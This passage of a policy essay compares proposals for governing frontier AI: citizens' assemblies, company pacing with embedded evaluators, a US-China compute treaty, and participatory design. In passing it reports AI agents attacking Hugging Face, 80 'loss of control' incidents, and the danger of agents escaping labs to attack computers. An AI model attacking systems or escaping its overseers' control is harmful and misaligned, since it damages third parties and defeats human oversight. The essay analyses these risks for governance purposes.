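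Which method is better depends on whether one region's choice affects other regions. The constitution could leave out how chatbots discuss religion, for example, but not whether they may help design a pathogen. Neither proposal includes a procedure for deciding whether a disagreement in an assembly involves such effects, and regions will disagree about that too.

### AI summaries and the companies that produce them

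If 100 million people each wrote 100 words in response to a consultation, one person reading full-time would need more than 300 years to read every answer. The organisers would therefore depend on AI models to summarise the answers, and those models have their own biases. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey.

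She suggests that several models could draft the text together, because their disagreements would leave a record for people to check. This would expose the quirks of a single model, but if most of the models share a bias, the text could still reflect it. A better check would be for a small team to read a random sample of 10,000 answers and compare them with the summary. The sample would come to about a million words, which the team could read in a few days. Taiwan's officials took a similar precaution when they read the records of their own assembly instead of relying on AI summaries.

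The companies would also be running a consultation on how they themselves should be governed, and could leave out or slant a question on whether governments should be able to halt the training of a new model. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, but in her plan the UN's main role comes in the final tier. To provide that guarantee, it would have to approve the questions and hold copies of the answers from the start. One Project avoids this problem by having a new body convene the assemblies, though that body would need funding from someone other than the AI companies.

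### Participation without free speech, and enforcement without Washington

Assembly members from authoritarian states may not be able to speak freely. A Chinese member might face trouble at home for criticising state surveillance, or might praise it out of fear. The organisers could hide members' identities, but a government might still identify them. Landemore's third tier depends on national assemblies, which would be harder to protect because the government could choose the organisers, the experts or the participants. Her first tier has a more basic problem in mainland China, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available. It would need the help of Chinese companies, which she invites to take part.

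One Project says GAIA could work without China if the democracies that control the supply of advanced chips coordinate enough. Restricting China's access to those chips might slow its developers, but China's open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and companies elsewhere use them widely. The restrictions would also impose a decision on 1.4 billion people who had no part in it, contrary to the principle that people affected by a decision should share control over it.

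The United States is a bigger obstacle. It has more influence over the chip supply than any other democracy and is home to most of the leading AI companies, so GAIA could hardly enforce its rules against American opposition. The Trump administration voted against even a scientific panel that had no powers. One Project cites a poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, but people who favour such panels may still object to a world body with power over American companies.

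The IAEA is of little use as a model for GAIA. It inspects under agreements that states have signed, and when it refers a serious violation to the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. One Project wants GAIA to avoid such vetoes, which would require these powerful states to give up a protection they kept even for nuclear weapons.

### Whether GAIA would move power to a new centre

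GAIA would take power from companies and governments, but it would also concentrate a great deal of power in one institution. It would write safety standards, direct companies towards public goals, administer the dividend and hold shares in the companies it regulated. A group that captured GAIA would gain more control over AI than any single company or government has now.

Lobbyists would have less to offer assembly members chosen by lot, who have no campaign donors and do not need to win re-election. But the permanent staff would prepare the evidence, choose the experts, turn broad goals into standards and stay on after each assembly ended. One Project itself recounts how American broadcasters lobbied away their public duties over several decades, and lobbyists could cultivate GAIA's staff over a similar period.

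Owning shares would also give GAIA a conflict of interest. If its safety experts wanted to delay a profitable model, the delay would reduce the value of GAIA's holdings and leave the public with less money to spend. One Project argues that ownership would change companies' aims from the inside. It might, but the financial pressure could also make GAIA less willing to delay unsafe models.

Leaving local matters to local assemblies makes the design less centralised, particularly for data centres and public services. But it matters who decides what counts as local, because a data centre affects a town's water, a region's electricity supply and the world's computing capacity. If GAIA can settle disputes over what is local in its own favour, it controls how much freedom local assemblies have. One Project also proposes no right for individuals to modify the models they use, so its plan leaves out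 half of the freedom promised in the argument for shared rules.

Separate institutions could hold these powers. One could set minimum safety rules, national funds could own the shares, and each country could decide how to spend its part of the dividend. An independent court could settle disputes over which matters are local. This would be closer to polycentric governance. Governments could start with the safety rules, which need international agreement far more than the dividend does.

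## Plans to slow frontier AI without a world authority

A world body like One Project's Global AI Assembly would take years to set up, even if the great powers agreed to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could become far more dangerous within months. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposes a slowdown that a single company could begin and that needs no world authority.

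Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

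Pacing, as he uses the word, is not a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

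1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

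"Democratic" in step two describes the countries where the companies are based, so a deal between Anthropic and OpenAI would qualify even if no voter or legislator took part. Amodei also wants legislation. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

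### Agreement from rivals, refusal from governments

Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have urged the US government to back an international slowdown, according to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, were hostile. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". He also says Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", but gives no source for the remark. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance.

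On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is the closest thing so far to step two.

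The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories accepted neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a signatory could speed up without breaking any promise in the accord.

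### What evaluators can see and publish

Step one has gone furthest. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal, as a comparison of METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows:

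| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months |
| Systems | On a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
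| Staff | May talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside those excluded subjects | A pre-approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR can now say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This is useful because readers will at least know when something important is missing.

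Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that METR's first study covers a single training run, that Transluce's lasts six weeks, and that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI has kept internal. He also notes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though such checks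 were the main purpose of evaluators in Amodei's plan.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired think it is retreating from Altman's promise. Although they had their own quarrel with OpenAI, the published terms support them, because assessors don't have an employee's access if they need permission to talk to most of the staff.

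Access is of limited use without enough time and people. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six evaluators at a company with thousands of employees will face the same difficulty.

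### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law is an obstacle to step two. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow development could count as such an agreement. If a court treated the pact as a "naked" restriction on output, it would be illegal whatever its effect on safety. Otherwise the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

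Amodei's plan could include checkpoints. For example, companies might agree that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass specified alignment tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight consider it much safer for companies to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, but then the companies would have no agreed pace.

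Amodei accepts that such coordination may need government mediation or a waiver. This obstacle is good for democracy because it gives elected officials a chance to set conditions, such as publishing the agreement or letting an outside body revise it, before a few companies decide how fast everyone else gets new technology.

Critics on the right think the companies would benefit too much even then. The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel, because established companies can afford the evaluators and legal work that would burden a newcomer. Rules limited to frontier models would spare most small firms, but would start to apply to a newcomer just as it became good enough to compete with Anthropic. An agreement could reduce this problem by basing its limits on a model's capabilities and having the government pay for the evaluations.

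### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang agree with Amodei that evaluators are necessary, but they see a race between companies inside a larger race between countries. American companies and officials argue that China will win if the United States slows down, which is the best excuse for continuing the domestic race.

They compare both to the stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place, but each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter goes after it only if he doubts the others will stay. In AI, the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

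Suppose two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. A rival that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 6. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 0.6.

Trust becomes harder to sustain as the number of rivals grows. If three rivals decide independently and each has a probability *p* of holding back, the chance that all three do is *p*³, which reaches 60% only when *p* is just over 84%. If *p* is 70%, which would be more than enough with one rival, the chance is only 34%. But rivals who can see one another do not decide independently. If all three would act together on the same public signal, a 60% chance that they follow it is enough. Reliable inspection makes each rival more trustworthy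 and lets them act together.

Landemore and Tang think the world can slow AI without a single power in charge, because the players in this game need assurance that the others are cooperating, not a ruler to force them to cooperate.

Their conclusion depends on the payoffs. Suppose that racing against a rival who holds back pays 12 instead of 6, because the winner gains a lasting commercial or military advantage:

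| Your choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 6 | 6 |
| Race, when a lone lead is worth more | 12 | 6 |

Racing now gives each side a higher payoff whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 6 each, although they would get 10 each if both held back. Assurance does not solve the problem, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gets 12 by racing and only 10 by holding back.

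A penalty for racing can restore the stag hunt. If fines or lost access to chips reduce the payoff from racing by 4 points, racing yields 8 points against a restrained rival and 2 against a racing one. Holding back is then best when the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. But if inspectors catch only half of the violations, the expected penalty falls to 2 points, and racing again yields at least as much as restraint. Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma therefore requires both good inspection and someone able to punish violators.

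### Which game the players are in

The companies' behaviour fits the stag hunt fairly well. The heads of Anthropic's main rivals endorsed its plan almost immediately, which would be odd if they thought they could win safely by racing. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI also paused some of its training and work on its next-generation model after the Hugging Face attack, before others had promised to do the same.

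Endorsing a plan, however, requires no sacrifice. OpenAI has since offered its evaluators less than Altman promised, and Anthropic did not delay its stock market flotation. Each company may be willing to hold back only until it has a chance at a large reward.

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" describes a prisoner's dilemma, because a president who believes it would see a Chinese slowdown as an opportunity. Beijing's response suggests a different problem. A government that regards pacing as a trick to preserve the American lead will doubt that the United States means to hold back at all. Assurance that the United States would hold back could ease Beijing's suspicion, but it could not change the mind of someone who thinks the winner takes everything.

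The evidence therefore supports Landemore and Tang's claims about companies better than their claims about governments. But payoffs depend partly on how dangerous people think racing is, which can change. If a government thought that racing while others held back carried a one-in-six chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing, the prize of 12 would be worth only 10 on average, no more than joint restraint. Evaluators who documented serious failures could make a slowdown more attractive even to a government that cared little about cooperation.

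The leader also has more room to slow down than in the model. The best downloadable AI models trail the best closed ones by about three months, so an American company could spend a few weeks on extra safety work without falling behind the downloadable ones. But repeated delays would eventually use up the lead.

### A citizens' assembly as witness

Evaluators alone cannot provide the assurance that Landemore and Tang want, because the companies choose them and define the risk thresholds they use to judge models. That may satisfy a company's own staff, but rival companies have reason to doubt the results, and rival governments have even more. Landemore and Tang want to add a citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides can believe. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the companies and national governments.

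An assembly could do some of this work well. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether a 1% risk of a serious accident is acceptable in return for faster medical research, because that is a question of values. Members chosen by lot would have no shares in Anthropic and no position in either country's military. If they found that a company had broken a commitment, their finding might be harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

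Assemblies would be much less useful for detecting secret work. Members could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would depend on evaluators for evidence and on companies to let the evaluators in. Some of that evidence would also have to stay secret because it would help attackers. Chinese and American intelligence officials would be unlikely to trust an assembly's account of what the other country was doing when they could rely on their own agencies. The assembly would probably have more influence on voters and smaller countries, which have no such agencies and whose pressure could help deter cheating.

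A world assembly advising on AI's pace would have the problems of any world assembly, including who chooses the experts who brief its members and whether people from authoritarian states can speak freely. It could also be too slow, because frontier companies may release several models in the time it takes to recruit and brief the members. A standing assembly that set thresholds in advance would cope better than one convened to judge each model.

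### A treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that governments stop the AI race, in a halt that could last for decades. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Amodei hopes for a shorter delay, of a year or two.

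The United States and China would lead a coalition with limits on training compute, research and the ownership of chips:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²²–10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification | Banned |
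| Owning more than 16 top-end chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) in one place | Only in monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of large groups of chips |

These limits are very low. EU law presumes systemic risk at ten times the ban's threshold, and California's law on frontier developers starts at a hundred times that threshold. Even Apertus, the Swiss public model, used nearly seven times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the same limit.

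The limit on chips makes the training limits easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the group would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for approval and about five years to reach the threshold for a ban. Inspectors could therefore focus on large facilities and ignore ordinary home computers, which avoids much of the surveillance that Howard feared. Training spread over many small groups of chips would be harder to catch.

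Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The coalition would also look for hidden chips using intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, and records of chip sales and electricity use. The US and Chinese governments could each check compliance in their own way, so neither would have to trust a neutral third party. The treaty would therefore give at least those two governments more convincing assurance than an assembly would.

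The agreement would also centralise a great deal of control. An Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the only members at first. Other states with power over AI development could join later, but Scher and colleagues want changes to need the agreement of only a few parties so that the council can act quickly. The United States and China contain roughly a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government. Reluctant countries could face economic sanctions under rules they had no part in writing.

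States and individuals would keep control over matters the treaty does not cover, such as privacy, AI in schools and what chatbots may discuss. People could continue using current models, and if the thresholds apply to each training run separately, most fine-tuning would stay unrestricted. But neither countries nor cooperatives could build their own frontier models. Researchers would lose some freedom to study and publish, and the council would presumably have a large say in which subjects were forbidden.

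Scher and colleagues concede that the proposed treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though in their view fewer than the present race creates. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between only those two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

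Whether a halt justifies the loss of democratic control depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing extinction at around 10%, and that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Someone who accepts these figures and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk can reasonably tolerate a very undemocratic council, but for someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000, the treaty would give two governments extraordinary power for little benefit. The treaty would be easier to accept if it expired unless national legislatures renewed it, because the public could then reconsider as the evidence changed.

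### Who gave the companies the right to set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but does not want the industry to decide how the public restrains it. Karpf objects in particular to the comparison between evaluators and bank supervisors, because the government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose heavy penalties, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. He expects METR's staff to end up like the auditors at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and thinks evaluators paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for one.

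Two changes would address much of this. A law could require companies to give evaluators access, so that a company could not expel an evaluator who embarrassed it. A public body could pay the evaluators' salaries from a levy on all frontier companies. Governments already have some power to act, too. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Evaluators could provide much better evidence for such cases if companies could not redact it from the version the state received.

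In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour. Nobody voted to build it, and companies ask the public only how to adjust the product. Amodei says AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", but he told an interviewer in February that he would not yet give representative governments input into Claude's constitution because legislatures are too slow.

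Lovely is right that the companies have left out the largest question, but his claim to know how people would answer it is less convincing. Most American voters expect AI to do more harm than good, yet many of them use it, and in a vote on stopping its development they would have to weigh the medicines and income they might lose. Elected legislatures could also have banned this work and have not, though failing to ban it is not the same as consenting to it.

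Others see a danger in governments having any say over the pace. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), recalls that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse. The model now looks primitive, and the feared disaster never came. He wants companies to fix specific faults, such as test environments that let models reach the internet, and worries that an international regime would import foreign restrictions on speech.

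He is right about fixing specific faults, and most of those fixes need no treaty. The fear about speech applies to rules on what a model may output much more than to limits on computing power, and a narrow agreement could avoid regulating speech altogether. But he advises Amodei to slow down if he wants to and let everyone else keep building, which assumes that other people's choices do not affect those who hold back. An agent that escapes from the least careful laboratory can attack anyone's computers. One mistaken warning in 2019 is weak evidence about models that have already done this.

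### One project or several

Merging AI projects would make it easier to slow down, because fewer developers would have to coordinate. A government could merge its country's frontier companies into a single national project, or governments could build advanced AI together in a world project. The managers could then spend an extra six months on safety without losing customers to a competitor. A national project would still face foreign rivals and might make them race harder. A world project could end the race if every capable country joined.

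The same arrangement would suit anyone who wanted to seize power. Whoever controlled the only frontier AI could use it for surveillance, propaganda or war, and no other developer would have a comparable system to resist with. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, even though the Pentagon could replace it. In a national project only individual employees could refuse, and AI may soon do much of their work. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He suggested some form of joint governance by democratically elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years". He has also written that the powerful AI he has in mind could arrive as soon as next year.

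Having more AI projects makes accidents more likely and monopoly less likely. If each project has a 10% chance of having reckless leaders, the chance that at least one of four independent projects has them is 34%. One reckless project may be enough to cause a disaster such as an escaped agent or a stolen weapon design. Suppose instead that each project has a 10% chance of having leaders who would take over the country if they could. In a single project, such leaders would face no rival of equal strength. With four projects, they would have to overcome the other three, and the chance that all four have such leaders is one in 10,000.

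People who fear accidents most therefore have reason to prefer fewer projects, while those who fear tyranny have reason to prefer more. How well having several projects protects against tyranny depends largely on how fast the leader can pull ahead. If recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few weeks into an overwhelming advantage, three slower rivals would offer little protection, and having several projects would still raise the risk of accidents.

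Scher and colleagues reject a joint project because nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to align superintelligence. Shared limits on training could bring some of the benefits of a joint project without a merger. Inspectors would have to watch several developers instead of one, but employees could still leave for a competitor, and governments and the public would still have more than one supplier.

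## What participatory governance would require

A citizens' assembly could help decide how fast AI advances, as Landemore and Tang propose, or it could write a report that nobody acts on. The outcome depends a good deal on choices that organisers make before the members first meet. Participatory governance, in which members of the public take part in decisions between elections and have some influence on the result, can fail in at least nine ways, and each suggests a requirement:

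| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| A decision that someone can still change | People discuss a product that is already finished |
| Public influence over the agenda | The organiser leaves out the most important question |
| A fair sample | The people who are easiest to reach speak for everyone else |
| Time and independent information | First impressions, or one side's briefing, decide the result |
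| A sound way to combine views | The order of voting picks the winner |
| A mandate | The organiser ignores any answer it dislikes |
| People able to carry out and check the decision | A promise lapses and nobody notices |
| A route of appeal | People whom the decision wrongs have no remedy |
| Funding independent of those governed | The sponsor ends the process when it becomes inconvenient |

An advisory exercise can do without some of these requirements, but a binding one needs them all, because a badly informed assembly can do more harm when officials can't ignore it.

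### When participation is worth the cost

Meeting all nine requirements takes substantial resources, and Himmelreich argues that AI does not justify using them. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out his reasoning before responding to it. He argues that participation may also lead to worse decisions, so it needs a special justification. It might be justified where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a system of cooperation. In Himmelreich's view, AI does none of these by itself. Courts could send people to prison before they used algorithms, and the pervasive effects come from the society around the algorithm.

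Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts have come to depend on it. That is largely true, but it is not enough reason to have an assembly govern AI, since people cannot opt out of accounting standards either and few would want an assembly to write them.

Harm to outsiders is a better reason for public control. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) see a stronger case for a democratic process when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the process. Releasing a model that could break into hospital computers would meet all three conditions. Users can change a chatbot's default tone, however, and Ovadya and colleagues would leave most choices of that kind to individuals. So Himmelreich's objection is persuasive for many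 everyday products but weak for frontier models.

The cost of participation also matters less for frontier AI than for small projects. *To be truly participative*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a crisis-reporting system in Malawi that community councils are meant to oversee. Travel, translation and pay for the participants cost more than a typical budget for developing AI. Paying 100 assembly members $100,000 each would cost $10 million a year, while developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions.

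### What participants can usually change

Most participatory AI projects give people a say only over details. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers from computing conferences that described using participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What participants did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
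| Helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influenced the model, for example its features or what it optimised | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out using AI | 0 |

Delgado and colleagues say that only "a handful" of projects let participants drive or own any part of the design, but do not count exactly how many gave them the power to decide. The zero in the last row is partly due to how the review searched for projects, since a project that participants had rejected would probably never have become a paper about designing an AI system. The review also missed journals and reports from outside computing.

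Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest that many wanted to do more but lacked the time, money or permission. One said that by "participatory" they meant two hours.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, mapped 131 projects that had a documented way for participants to influence decisions, a criterion that leaves out many of the weakest projects. Of the 131, 85 involved people in defining the problem and 72 in governance, but only 16 involved them in training a model and nine in developing one. Mushkani classed just three as co-governance. Neither this collection nor the earlier one is a representative sample, but in both the public rarely helps train or develop the model.

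Timing also matters. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws on nine projects to argue that early engagement can reveal cultural or ethical problems before they become entrenched, whereas late consultation often feels tokenistic. The problem is worse for frontier models, because a developer that has already paid to train one has a strong reason to release it whatever an assembly says. The best time to ask the public what would make a model safe enough to release is therefore before training begins.

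### The decisions involved in building a model

People cannot influence an agenda if they do not know which decisions exist. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) trace where these decisions arise. They work in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

| Stage | A question for the public |
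|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should anyone use AI for this at all? |
| Data | Which sources may developers use, and what must they leave out? |
| Labelling | Whose judgement counts when people label the same example differently? |
| Choice of architecture | How much do explainability and energy use matter? |
| Training objective | How should developers weigh accuracy, safety, fairness and cost? |
| Fine-tuning | Which values should guide the model's answers? |
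| Evaluation and release | How safe must the model be, and has it met that standard? |
| Use | Which outside sources may the model consult, and which principle wins when two conflict? |

Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums left out questions about authorising or releasing AI systems. Asking these questions would give the public influence over larger decisions, even with the same participants and budget.

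Few people could choose between two AI architectures, but someone who has never written code can say whether a hiring tool should have to explain its rejections. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public could express preferences about such properties and leave the engineering to specialists. Their proposal responds to a common objection that most people know too little about AI to take part. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that participants had no "idea of how the underlying technology works".

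Another suggestion is that advocacy groups with technical expertise could represent the public. That would save time, but organisers would have to decide which groups speak for the people they claim to represent.

### Who takes part and what they learn

The right sample depends on the decision. For software that assesses benefit claims, claimants should probably have more seats than their share of the population would give them. For a frontier model that could cause damage anywhere, the affected group includes almost everyone.

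Organisers often pick whoever is convenient. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, and some used stand-ins, such as teachers playing the part of children in an education project. An interviewee from industry described asking colleagues to represent their own demographic groups, although technology workers may have little else in common with those groups. Choosing people by lot takes this decision away from the organiser, but the sample can still be skewed if most of those invited refuse. Paying participants helps, since an unpaid assembly is easiest to attend for people with spare time and money.

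Participants also need time to change their minds. OECD researchers who examined close to 300 deliberative processes looked for at least one full day of learning and discussion, a standard that Taiwan's afternoon assembly would not have met. An academic building a tool to allocate resources told Delgado and colleagues that many participants' priorities were very different by the end. Someone might begin by wanting resources close to home, then start to wonder about poverty and income in other areas, a change that a two-minute survey would have missed.

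Independent information may become harder to provide. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, warns that citizens increasingly read, deliberate and decide through AI. If assembly members prepare to vote on rules for AI companies by asking those companies' chatbots, the companies will influence the briefing without speaking to the assembly. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting both companies and critics submit evidence, and by letting members call their own witnesses.

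### Why a majority can contradict itself

Even a fair and well-informed group may have no consistent collective preference. Suppose three council members rank three model constitutions, which put safety, privacy and free expression first:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Safety | Privacy | Expression |
| Ben | Privacy | Expression | Safety |
| Chloe | Expression | Safety | Privacy |

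Ada and Chloe prefer safety to privacy, Ada and Ben prefer privacy to expression, and Ben and Chloe prefer expression to safety. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, in which each constitution loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the winner. If the council first compares safety with privacy, safety wins and then loses to expression. If it starts with privacy and expression, privacy wins and then loses to safety.

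The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting method completely solves the problem. Any method that always turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking has at least one serious flaw: it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, lets a third option change how two others compare, or gives one person all the power.

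Collective decisions can still be meaningful. The cycle cannot arise if members agree that the options lie on a single scale, say from cautious to permissive, and each prefers options closer to their own position. Discussion may help them find such a scale. If it doesn't, organisers can at least settle on a voting method before anybody knows whom it will favour.

Numbers are easier to combine because they lie on a scale. For safety thresholds, Bachmann and colleagues point to methods based on the median, or middle answer. If five people propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the median is 3%. The person who wants 10% cannot raise the median by asking for 100% instead, although that would raise the average from 4.2% to 22.2%.

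Bachmann and colleagues also warn of the "no-show paradox", in which some voting methods leave a person worse off for having voted. An AI system that takes account of people's stated preferences could have the same fault. They propose testing for it by comparing the system's answers with and without each person's input.

### How much power a process has

Ovadya and colleagues measure how far an authority, such as a company, has handed a decision to a democratic process. Their Democracy Levels run from 0 to 5, and they illustrate them with rules on how AI may persuade people:

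| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The public makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The public's rules apply unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The public's rules apply unless they are unworkable |
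| 4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned release of a model, triggers a new binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold these processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at level 1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the principles. With the same participants and votes, the exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had settled in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them, and it would have reached level 3 if the company had made a binding promise to adopt them.

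A high level does not guarantee quality. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about individual posts, makes binding rulings at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess how good the process is, how well the authority can commit itself, and whether outsiders trust the result. They see a danger in handing power to a process that leaves its members uninformed or is easy to manipulate.

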